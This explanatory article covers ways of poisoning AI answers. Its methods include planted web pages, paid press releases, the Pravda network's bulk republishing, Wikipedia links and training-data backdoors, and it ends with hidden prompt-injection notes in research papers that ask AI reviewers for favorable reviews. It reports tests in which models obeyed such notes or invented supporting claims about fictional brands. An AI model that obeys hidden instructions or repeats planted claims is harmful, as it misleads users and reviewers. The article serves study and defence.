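In February 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website about which technology journalists are best at eating hot dogs. He invented a contest in South Dakota and put himself first. The page gave no instructions to AI systems and didn't get much traffic. Within 24 hours, both ChatGPT and Google were repeating its claims as fact, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

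Germain's test used an easy question. Probably nobody else had ever ranked journalists by hot-dog eating, so an AI system that searched for an answer had only one page to go on. A false claim about a famous phone would have to compete with thousands of honest reviews. He similarly expects AI to do well on Plato's main ideas, which many sources agree about, and badly on product recommendations, local businesses and recent news.

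A Business Insider reporter, Katie Notopoulos, then published a rival article naming herself champion, but it failed to displace Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC report and several blog posts had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC report said it was false. Such answers are unstable, however. Gizmodo later found that Google's AI answer no longer named any champion and that ChatGPT also seemed to leave Germain out. But he had planted a second story, about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When a Scientific American journalist searched for it while interviewing him, Google's AI Overview (the summary above its search results) described two of his invented officers.

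Businesses use the same method on questions whose answers can make them money. *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (Phan Nay, 2026) reports that a writer paid about US$80 for a press release that called their book on search optimisation "bestselling". Hundreds of sites republished the release, including the Associated Press and Yahoo. Google's AI Overview then recommended the book to someone searching for bestsellers on the subject and cited the copies as evidence. An AI reader that counts sources would treat the copies as hundreds of separate reports, some from well-known outlets.

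In China this has become an open trade. For its annual consumer-rights broadcast in March 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV had an industry insider make up a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing". According to Caixin Global (2026), he used software to generate more than ten fake articles about it, and two AI models ranked it highly within days. China Media Project (2026) reports that he had bought the software on an ordinary shopping site, where three months of such a service costs between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform. Neither this sales claim nor the staged demonstration shows how often such services work for paying customers.

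### Which pages AI search relies on

How easily someone can plant a claim depends partly on which pages an AI system reads, and these aren't always the top results of an ordinary search. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites an audit of 55,393 Google queries in which nearly 30% of the domains cited by AI Overviews were missing from the first page of results beneath them. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that AI search was significantly less likely than ordinary search to draw on popular websites or on educational and government institutions. It was also less consistent when the researchers repeated a query.

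The systems also differ from one another. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that ChatGPT and Gemini shared on average only 5.4% of their displayed domains for the same query. ChatGPT stated a personal preference for a product in 79% of the answers that recommended one, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. The recommended product could change when the researchers asked again. A single answer, such as those Germain and CCTV obtained, can therefore show that a trick is possible but not how often it works.

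One study reviewed in *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that AI search strongly favors third-party coverage over a company's own pages. On widely covered topics, this preference may limit self-promotion, but it also gives anyone planting a claim a good reason to put it on somebody else's site, as the book's author did with the press release.

Users seldom catch the result. *User First Intelligence* cites a 2025 study in which people clicked a link inside an AI summary on only 1% of their visits to pages with such a summary. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) compared three AI search systems on 602 prompts and found that ChatGPT cited fewer sources than Perplexity or Google, but that each page it cited had more influence on the answer. A planted page might therefore do more damage when cited by ChatGPT than when cited by the other two.

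### Tests with invented products

The first experiments on this problem used closed collections of documents. In the 2024 PoisonedRAG experiment, Zou and colleagues changed a system's answers by adding a handful of documents directly to its collection. On the open web, an attacker must first get a page into the search results.

Later researchers tested commercial systems. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, considers the tests by Nestaas and colleagues (2025) the strongest published demonstration across several systems. Their planted text raised the rate at which AI systems recommended an invented camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. In an earlier test on a Perplexity model, a planted instruction moved a product up by about three places. The survey points out that the researchers supplied the page addresses in the Perplexity test, so it doesn't show how hard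 it is to get a page found. Both sets of tests planted instructions to the model, which a filter might catch.

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, tested altered pages that contained no instructions to the AI. They collected real search results for 225 products in 15 categories, from phones to restaurants, and saved ten pages for each product. In the top three pages, they replaced the main brand with an invented one and kept everything else, including the page's address and the praise for the real product. They then asked 12 models for recommendations. The share of products for which a model recommended the invented brand ranged from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for the worst open model. Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 47.6%. With the original pages, no model named an invented brand in any of 275 trials. All the models could have been current choices for a product built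 in early 2026, though newer ones have come out since.

How often the models recommended an invented product depended heavily on its type, averaging 81.7% for restaurants but 22.8% for phones and computers. Luo and Chen found that models were least likely to recommend invented products in categories where they already named the same real brands without searching, which fits the cases of Germain's hot dogs and DeBank.

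The paper's title refers to a narrower experiment with six open models and three categories of digital products. A single altered page in first place misled the two most vulnerable models in 27% of cases and the least vulnerable in about 2%. The same page in any lower position had almost no effect.

Some models added supporting claims that were not in the altered pages. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both recommended a fictional screen protector and made such claims about its popularity or testing, including that technical forums often recommended it. A user who saw such an answer would think several independent sources agreed.

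All this happened in a laboratory, on saved pages, and the main experiment assumed that whoever planted the text already held the top three results, which would be hard to achieve for many searches. But in the saved results, which were mostly Chinese, at least 52% of first-place pages were on forums, blogs and similar sites where any account holder can write. A person who saw only those ten pages, with the invented brand in the top three, might also have believed in it, so the result shows the risk of trusting a few search results more than a weakness peculiar to AI. Unlike the AI, though, a shopper may notice an unfamiliar name and look it up.

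Simple defences did badly. Telling the models to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands raised the rate among the six closed models by an average of 24 percentage points, apparently because it made them focus on the planted name. Accepting only brands that appeared in at least four of the ten pages removed the fake in 90% of cases, but also removed 63% of legitimate recommendations. Moving pages that anyone can write to the bottom of the list avoided that loss, but only reduced the rate among the open models from 50.4% to 42.1%.

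### Optimisation or manipulation

Marketers call their work on AI answers generative engine optimisation, or GEO. Researchers introduced the term for a quite harmless practice, rewriting a page to make it more visible in generated answers. For example, a hotel that states its prices clearly so that a chatbot can find them helps both itself and its guests.

Edward Sturm, a search consultant whom Phan Nay interviewed, defends most of his profession. He says marketers mainly want customers to see their products, and that the threat of defamation suits or a search-engine ban keeps them from spreading lies. He is more worried by hidden instructions like those Microsoft found, because people can plant them anonymously. Ordinary methods also seem to work better. *What Drives AI Citations?* cites a recent benchmark in which most techniques aimed specifically at AI answers were useless or harmful,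 while conventional search optimisation still worked.

But Sturm's deterrents only work on a business that has a reputation to protect. The seller of an invented brand can abandon it and invent another. Competition also encourages businesses to poison AI answers. The founder of one Chinese GEO company told CCTV that his clients all hope their rivals will refrain from doing this while they do it themselves, according to China Media Project. If buyers see only three recommendations, an honest firm may lose its place to one that poisons the answers.

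Another objection comes from Germain, who argues that readers can easily discount a boast on someone's own website because they can see whose website it is, whereas a chatbot repeats it in the AI company's voice. Ahmed Al-Rawi, a disinformation researcher at Simon Fraser University, told Phan Nay that others could use the same loopholes to target vulnerable groups. He thinks no system can block every attempt and advises users to check other sources. His advice is sound for an individual, but the 1% click rate suggests that few will follow it. *Position* (2026) instead calls for governance of GEO, including disclosure.

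Whether a claim is true and whether the reader can tell who is making it seem to be better tests of manipulation than whether the text is hidden or addresses an AI directly. Unit 42's article opens with a note telling AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to obey them, which is planted text but does no harm. The "bestselling" press release, by contrast, was public, signed and addressed to nobody in particular.

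Self-promotional rankings are the hardest to classify. A software company publishes a list of the ten best products of its kind and puts its own first, and it may sincerely believe the ranking. PPC Land reports that by May 2025 search specialists had noticed AI Overviews citing such lists as authoritative. The list is ordinary advertising on the company's website, but it becomes misleading when an AI repeats the ranking without saying that the top-ranked company wrote it. The AI company could prevent this by naming the source in the same sentence. Google told Phan Nay that it had already acted against low-quality lists that promote particular brands. Its spam rules now explicitly mention attempts to manipulate AI answers. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, Google describes this change as a clarification of rules it was already enforcing.

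## The Pravda network, Wikipedia and false content published for chatbots to find

Hundreds of sites copied the one paid press release about the "bestselling" book. The Pravda network copies on a far larger scale and for political ends. It is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media, Russian officials and pro-Kremlin channels on the messaging app Telegram, using software to translate it into dozens of languages. The sites have names such as NATO.News-Pravda.com and Trump.News-Pravda.com and publish nothing original.

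VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. VIGINUM identified the network's administrator as TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. VIGINUM's first report listed five domains. By 2026 NewsGuard was counting nearly 300 active sites.

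The usual estimate of the network's output, more than 3.6 million articles a year, comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The nonprofit counted what ten randomly chosen sites published over 48 hours in early 2025 and scaled up the result. NewsGuard and others have since quoted the estimate as the number of articles published in 2024, although nobody counted that year's articles. The estimate was probably too low, because the sample left out the site aimed at the United States, which published more in 48 hours than all ten sampled sites together. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) gives a figure of 6.3 million for 2025.

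Very few people read what the network publishes. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and at least half of the network's Telegram channels had eight followers or fewer.

### Who the sites are for

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the Pravda network's intended audience was probably software. It introduced the term "LLM grooming" for publishing text in bulk so that large language models will repeat it. The network's sites are hard for people to use, with no search box, unreliable scrolling and photos that overlap the text. Their managers made no visible effort to attract readers, although other Russian operations have spent heavily on this. VIGINUM had also found that the sites used search-engine optimisation.

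NewsGuard also cites a January 2025 talk in which John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The Pravda network had spread some of Dougan's stories, but NewsGuard offers no evidence that he runs it.

This evidence is all circumstantial. Cheap automation could also explain the clumsy websites, and search-engine optimisation reaches people as well as chatbots. The American Sunlight Project also argued from timing, dating the network to February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. But a footnote in the same report puts the founding in early 2022, and *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, traces the wider network back to 2014. If the earlier dates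 are right, the managers didn't start the network with chatbots in mind, though they may have come to see them as an audience later.

The American Sunlight Project itself lists two other possible motives, which could apply alongside the first. One is to saturate the web so that people and other publishers come across the claims. The other is to make the claims more believable by having people see them in several places.

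DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) makes a stronger claim, calling the network "almost certainly" an attempt to shape AI answers. It points out that the English-language site gives crawlers a full list of its pages. Common Crawl held 37 of the site's articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Such lists are normal on sites whose owners want search engines to find them, so they are weak evidence of a special interest in AI. By contrast, the pages of Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, load their text in a way that Common Crawl's crawler can't read, so the archived copies are mostly empty.

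### A third of answers or one in twenty

NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Donald Trump's Truth Social network had never been available in Ukraine, but when NewsGuard asked why the country's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned it, six of the ten chatbots accepted that he had.

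NewsGuard's figures fall well short of proving, as it claimed, that millions of the network's articles were now part of what Western AI systems say. The chatbots cited 92 different articles from the network, and 56 answers linked to one of its false stories. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, so at least 95 did so without linking to the network. Some of these may have come from the two chatbots, out of ten, that never cited sources. But a chatbot could also have found the same claims in the Russian state media that the network copies.

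About seven weeks after NewsGuard published its audit, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran a test with a very different result, reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Two thirds of the false answers came from Gemini, and nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot.

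The study, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, is smaller than 416 answers might suggest, because they all respond to the same 13 questions. The 5% figure also leaves out a problem with the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without endorsing the claim. Only one of them explicitly identified the site as a source of disinformation, and a third of them presented it as one side of conflicting reports.

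### How the questions change the result

A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written as if by someone who wanted false text, and some included attempts to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Answers to these prompts show how useful a chatbot might be to a propagandist, but reveal little about what an ordinary reader sees.

Smaller differences in wording also matter. NewsGuard's published example was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which presumes that he banned it, so a chatbot must either accept or challenge that premise. The version in the later study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), is "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which makes it easier to say no.

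In *Talking points*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) found that almost a fifth of answers from four chatbots to questions about the war in Ukraine cited Russian state-attributed sources. The Insider reports that ChatGPT cited such sources nearly three times as often when the wording was manipulative as when it was neutral. The rate also varied by topic and was 28.5% for questions about Ukrainian conscription and perceptions of NATO, but 10% or less for war crimes and refugees.

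The two teams also marked answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Alyukov and colleagues tested fewer chatbots, and by then NewsGuard's report had put rebuttals of some of the claims online, where a chatbot could find them. NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its results for each chatbot, so nobody else can work out how much each of these differences contributed.

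Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results to data voids, topics with little reliable coverage. Three of their questions were about broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and none of these produced a Pravda link. All 34 links came from narrow questions, 14 from NewsGuard's questions and 20 from questions the researchers had modelled on obscure Pravda stories. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of questions, and that a network trying to exploit data voids would choose niche subjects instead of copying everything.

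The researchers' evidence explains well why chatbots cite the sites, but it can't rule out intent. Germain planted his hot-dog article on purpose, and it too succeeded because it had no competition. A network that copies everything will fill some gaps without looking for them. An invented event also creates its own gap, since reliable outlets seldom report that something didn't happen. The researchers accept that people may create some data voids artificially. So the gaps in coverage and the deliberate planting may both be real, and more reliable reporting on obscure subjects would help in either case.

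### Audits of newer chatbots

Several teams tested more recent chatbots in 2026. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) summarises the largest audit, from their paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit that rates news sites, reports the highest rate in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a joint test with NewsGuard, and InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports a study by the British think tank Demos.

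| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, asked in three ways | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 questions, each asked 32 times | 5% supported the claim |
| Marchl and colleagues, 2026 | 10 Russian claims, Claude only | 15% repeated the claim for typical users |
| NPR, 2026 | 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims, asked in two ways | About a quarter did not fully debunk it |
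| Demos, in InternetUA, 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned Russian group | About 17% supported the claim; 31% used it without naming its origin |
| GDI, 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim, often with its source or a warning |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | 6,000 questions drawn from propaganda and news | Under 10% matched the propaganda |

Greene and Shapiro used software to write their questions and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Even on questions about narratives the Kremlin was pushing, under 10% of answers gave the Kremlin's view, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's view also questioned it. Gemini never cited Kremlin sites, Claude was best at correcting Kremlin views, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with them, but no company did best on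 every measure.

They say earlier studies overstated the problem mainly because their samples were too small. Size can't be the whole explanation, since a small sample makes a result less certain but doesn't by itself push it upwards. Choosing claims because they are false, recent and poorly covered makes the problem look bigger than it is.

GDI did this deliberately, to find out what happens in the worst case. For example, it asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large whether Russia had taken a Ukrainian village called Volnoye, a claim found only in Russian state-aligned sources. In one answer Mistral simply said yes. Claude repeated the claim but attributed it to Russia's Ministry of Defense and added that it had found no independent confirmation. When Claude repeated a claim, it presented it as true 28% of the time, compared with 48% for Mistral. That is about 20% of all Claude's answers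 and 34% of all Mistral's, far below the headline 70%. The answers also varied between attempts. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times and got four quite different kinds of answer.

Marchl and colleagues, who work for NewsGuard, report a "sharp increase" in Claude's use of Russian sources. Their 15% is three answers out of 20, so one answer more or fewer would change it by five percentage points. The result is a reason to test again with more questions, but not strong evidence of a decline. In the same article, Marc Faddoul, director of the nonprofit AI Forensics, suggests that press coverage may have made the network easier to find. Search engines rank a page partly by the links to it, so an article exposing a Pravda site could raise the site's ranking by linking to it.

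NPR's audit, unlike the others, compared chatbots with the search engines people would otherwise use. It counted a search engine as failing if the only relevant results on its first page repeated the falsehood. By that standard, the six chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results. The search engines' AI summaries failed more often, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the claims. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use.

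Google is probably right about that, but these audits can't show how often real users receive propaganda, because AI companies don't publish what people ask. NPR and Alyukov's team also tested only in English, and results may be worse in languages with fewer reliable sources.

GDI tested Claude with and without a blocklist of 191 sites. Without the blocklist, the search results for 30 of 34 answers included at least one of the sites. With it, the results for only one answer did. But Claude agreed with the false claim about as often either way, in 10 and 13 of the 34 answers. These numbers are small, but they fit NewsGuard's warning that blocking the Pravda sites would leave the same falsehoods available from their original sources.

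### Links from Wikipedia

A claim from the network can also reach an AI reader through a site that people trust. In March 2025, DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst reported finding 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Russian Wikipedia had 922, Ukrainian 580 and English 133. Many of the pages were biographies or timelines of the war.

A chatbot that reads one of these pages gets the claim in Wikipedia's words, and text extraction may drop the footnote citing the claim's source. An agent that follows the footnote will reach the Pravda site. DFRLab also worries that the links let material from sanctioned outlets such as RT back into Wikipedia under another name.

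DFRLab asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini about the Pravda network's content, and none of them warned against the sites. This shows that the chatbots could reach the sites, but not that they found them through Wikipedia. DFRLab didn't trace any false claim from a Pravda site through Wikipedia to an AI answer. It also doesn't report how many of the links Wikipedia's volunteer reviewers removed, before or after its count.

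The article describes the links as strategic, but it doesn't identify who added them, and ordinary editing could also explain much of the pattern. On Ukrainian Wikipedia, pages with these links were often about Russian military losses, which a Kremlin operative would have little reason to publicise. A volunteer looking for local news may have found the network's copy before the original.

Intent is hard to prove from an edit alone. A page's history records the account, the time and the words that changed, but not the editor's reasons. Even if the editor was clearly lying, the false sentence would mislead people as well as chatbots, so it wouldn't show which the editor was targeting.

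Leaked plans can give better evidence. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes files linked to the Social Design Agency, a Russian company that runs influence campaigns. According to the article's text in Jewish World Review, the aim was to capture search traffic and influence AI chatbots. One proposal, dated two months before Armenia's June 2026 election, was to copy Wikipedia and add Russia-friendly passages to its most-read pages. The copy would have no independent editors to remove them. The reporters found three Wikipedia-style sites for Armenia, which a hosting company had recently suspended. The prime minister whom the false stories targeted won decisively.

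RBC-Ukraine reports that a German project in the same files involved about 200,000 web pages and a plan to "train" six AI platforms. An outsider can't train another company's model and can only publish text and hope the model takes it in, so the phrase may be partly a sales pitch. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Most of the files carry no company logo, but Thomas Rid, a disinformation specialist at Johns Hopkins University, assumes the leak is genuine, according to osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*. The files show that some Russian operators want to reach AI readers, which makes it more plausible that the Pravda network has the same aim but doesn't prove it.

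*Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (Gray, 2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that openly posts falsehoods for AI systems to pick up. Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

Hal Triedman and two colleagues studied deep-research agents, which read many sources and write a long report. They found that these agents often relied on the same few Reddit and Wikipedia pages for a whole topic, however the user phrased the question. Indicator reports that, in a demonstration by the researchers, adding as few as 13 words to one such page led the agents to recommend things that don't exist, including a cryptocurrency called BananaCoin.

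### Search results and training data

Most of these audits tested chatbots that search the web when asked a question. New text can affect such a chatbot within a day, and the company can block a site just as quickly. Mezha reports that in NewsGuard's general audits, the share of answers that repeated false news claims rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi attributes the rise to chatbots that once declined to answer but now rely on live search results. In January 2026 the rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

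Text that a model absorbs in training takes longer to have an effect and is harder to remove. Carlini and co-authors showed in 2023 that a false Wikipedia edit could enter training data even if editors soon reversed it, provided it was on the page when the archive copied it. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a much narrower effect than changing what a model says about a war. DFRLab looked for absorbed propaganda in Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. When given the first sentence of a 2023 RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the rest almost word for word. DFRLab couldn't properly test for the Pravda network because most of the network's articles appeared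 after the model's training data ended in December 2023. The same method found nothing from another Russian operation, Reliable Russian News, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. A page in the archive therefore doesn't necessarily end up in a model. Developers can also remove known sites before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open European model whose developers did this with the Pravda domains.

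## Hidden notes to AI reviewers in research papers

In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that some researchers had hidden notes in their papers, in white or tiny text, asking chatbots for a favorable review. The notes were meant for a much smaller audience than the Pravda sites, which are open to any chatbot. They were aimed at chatbots used by the few referees who advise a conference or journal on whether to accept a paper. Referees are supposed to judge the paper themselves, but some upload it to a chatbot and submit what it writes.

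Nikkei found the notes in 17 papers, mostly in computer science, on arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers that authors post before peer review). The lead authors worked at 14 institutions, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the US, according to Techdirt's *Is Including Hidden AI Prompts In Academic Papers Gaming The Peer Review*. Nature soon counted 18 papers and 44 institutions. Nature seems to have included every author's institution, while Nikkei included only the lead authors', so the higher count doesn't mean that the practice had spread.

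These were attempts to influence real reviews, but no report identifies a review that a note changed. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, also found 18 papers and sorted them by the instructions in their notes. Ten had instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three had an outline of the whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. The same searches found no notes on four other preprint servers or in published journal papers. Lin treats the count as a minimum because authors can put a note in the version that referees see and remove it before anyone else reads the paper.

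Much of the wording was copied. Seven papers contained the same line, which Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia, had posted on X in November 2024 to show how it changed a ChatGPT review. In *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, the statistician Andrew Gelman traces the idea to that post and to a research paper from the following month, both of which were meant as warnings.

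### The trap defence

Some authors admitted that the notes were inappropriate, and at least one planned to withdraw a paper. Nature's *Scientists hide messages in papers to game AI peer review* (Gibney, 2025) reported that several papers would be removed from preprint servers. Frank Rudzicz of Dalhousie University, a co-author of two of the papers, told Gelman that another co-author had added the notes without his knowledge, according to The Washington Post's *Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers*. That is quite possible, since the notes would be as hard for co-authors to see as for referees.

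A Waseda professor defended the practice to Nikkei, calling the note "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Many conferences ban reviewers from using AI this way, and the note does not affect referees who obey the ban. The complaint about referees is also fair, since the ecologist Timothée Poisot once received a review that still contained a chatbot's offer of a revised version "with improved clarity and structure".

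But a trap works only if its author can tell when it has caught someone. A chatbot that obeys a request for praise produces a review much like one from a person who enjoyed the paper, so the author gets a better score without finding out who used a chatbot. Lin points out that a real trap would ask for something neutral or plainly wrong, such as a review of a different paper. The employers in Khodayari and colleagues' collection did this by asking for a telltale phrase in job applications, and some open-source maintainers do it to expose bots. None of the 18 notes made such a request. The three that supplied an outline are the hardest to defend, because a few harmless criticisms make it harder to spot that a chatbot wrote the review.

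Lin calls the notes a questionable research practice, a less serious category than misconduct. He says their near-identical wording suggests that authors were copying each other more than devising their own deceptions. Copying may explain how an author came to use a note, but it doesn't make the note a trap.

### A note in a published paper

In October 2026 a Taylor & Francis journal, *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, published a paper that still contained its hidden note to AI reviewers. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University in Montreal, drew attention to it on LinkedIn. She told Jones (*More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers*, 2026) that referees were not reading papers, authors were gaming the system, and publishers were leaving checks such as final copyediting to machines.

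The publisher retracted the paper for breaching its editorial policies, Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reported on November 19. The authors confirmed that they had hidden the note in a revised manuscript, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). They apparently added it after the first round of review.

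Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* (2026) describes a second find, by Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden who looks for problems in published research. An SSRN preprint had a note inside a figure, in tiny letters that matched the color of the graph. The note isn't in the journal version. Lin had found no notes on SSRN in 2025, but had searched for blunt demands for praise. This note asked for a balanced but ultimately favorable review, a request that is harder to find with a search phrase and would probably produce a more believable review.

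### Whether the notes work

The broadest test so far is *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 12 models review 898 papers from three AI conferences, NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025, with and without a hidden instruction to be positive. Human readers would have seen only an ordinary notice in its place. Among papers that a model first rated below 8 out of 10 (8 means "accept" at ICLR), the researchers counted how many reached 8 when the instruction was added.

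| Model | Papers rated below 8 without a note | Share of those that reached 8 with a note |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88–97% | 0.3–4.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53–100% | 0–7.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79–91% | 7–8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13–44% | 63–69% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6–29% | 25–68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28–70% | 26–94% |

The ranges cover the three conferences. All these models now have successors, and all but GPT-5.4 are small or cheap versions, though a referee in a hurry might well use one.

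The note worked on Gemini 3 Flash in about two thirds of cases, but the model had already given 87% of the ICLR 2025 papers at least 8 without one, so the note could help only about 40 of 300. (ICLR had accepted most of the papers in that sample, which partly explains the high scores.) With GPT-5.4, a note could have helped an author far more, but it was very unlikely to work. Li and colleagues also report that the notes softened criticism even in resistant models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 making fewer negative points about 39% of the papers. This is weaker evidence, because the number of points in a review can vary from one attempt to the next without any note.

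*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) reports much stronger effects from tests of ten models on 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. A favorable note raised the share of papers that GPT-5 mini would accept from 54% to 100%. Human referees had given 43% positive scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro would accept 94% without a note, so a favorable one could hardly raise its rate, but an unfavorable one cut it to zero. Three open models barely reacted to either note. More than half of their reviews also gave scores that don't exist on the review form. Keuper speculates that models that follow instructions precisely are easier to manipulate.

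The hidden notes thus always worked on GPT-5 mini in one experiment and seldom in the other. This is partly because Keuper counted a "borderline accept" as a success. But Li and colleagues saw GPT-5 mini's score rise at all for only 10% to 20% of the low-rated papers, so the threshold can't explain the whole difference. Their note bluntly told the model to drop earlier instructions, the kind of order developers train models to refuse. Keuper's note described the paper as good and asked for high scores, and it sat at the start of the user's message, where a model could take it for the referee's own opinion. In a separate test on Gemini 3 Flash, Li and colleagues found that wording mattered more than position or repetition. The low rates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 might therefore be higher with a gentler note.

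The notes that authors had used in their papers may have done less. In *Publish to Perish* (2025), Collu and colleagues put one of them into papers and asked GPT-4o for reviews. The reviews included negative points even though the note asked for them to be left out, and the model already rated the papers so highly that the note's request for praise made no clear difference. In an informal test, Lin found that a note had no effect when the user explicitly asked the chatbot for criticism. But Tomorrow's Publisher describes an experiment in JAMA Network Open in which stricter instructions did not reliably protect against hidden notes. In the experiment's simulated medical reviews, hidden notes raised the acceptance rate from zero to almost 100% under some conditions.

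A hidden note can work only if the software that reads the file picks up its text. Keuper found that ChatGPT read white or tiny text but Gemini's web service did not, apparently because Gemini worked from an image of the page. To make AI reviewers more resistant, Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SafeReview*, trained one model to write increasingly effective hidden notes and another to give the same review with or without them. They report that the second model became harder to mislead.

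None of this would stop an author who sways AI reviewers without hidden text. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) shows that rephrasing the abstract without changing the science raised scores by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 mini. This took about five minutes and cost about a dollar per paper. An editor could hardly forbid it, since authors polish abstracts all the time.

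### Rules for authors and referees

ICLR, one of the largest machine learning conferences, banned manipulative hidden notes for its 2026 meeting and classed them as research misconduct. Guidelines in South Korea also ban them, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

Rules for referees vary much more. Lin cites a survey of the top 100 medical journals in which 46% prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. ICLR lets authors and referees use AI if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result. Li and colleagues cite a Nature survey in which more than half of researchers said they used AI when reviewing, often against the rules.

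ICML, another large machine learning conference, offered reviewers two policies in 2026. One prohibited AI altogether, and the other allowed it for understanding a paper and polishing a review. No reviewer who strongly preferred the second had to work under the first. The organisers then hid instructions in every submitted paper for any AI that reviewers used, a practice ICLR had forbidden to authors.

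### How ICML caught its referees

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 for each paper and used hidden text to tell any AI system to include both in its review. The chance of drawing a particular pair is less than one in ten billion, so a referee is very unlikely to write both by accident. A person also checked every match, in case the referee was only mentioning the hidden text. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

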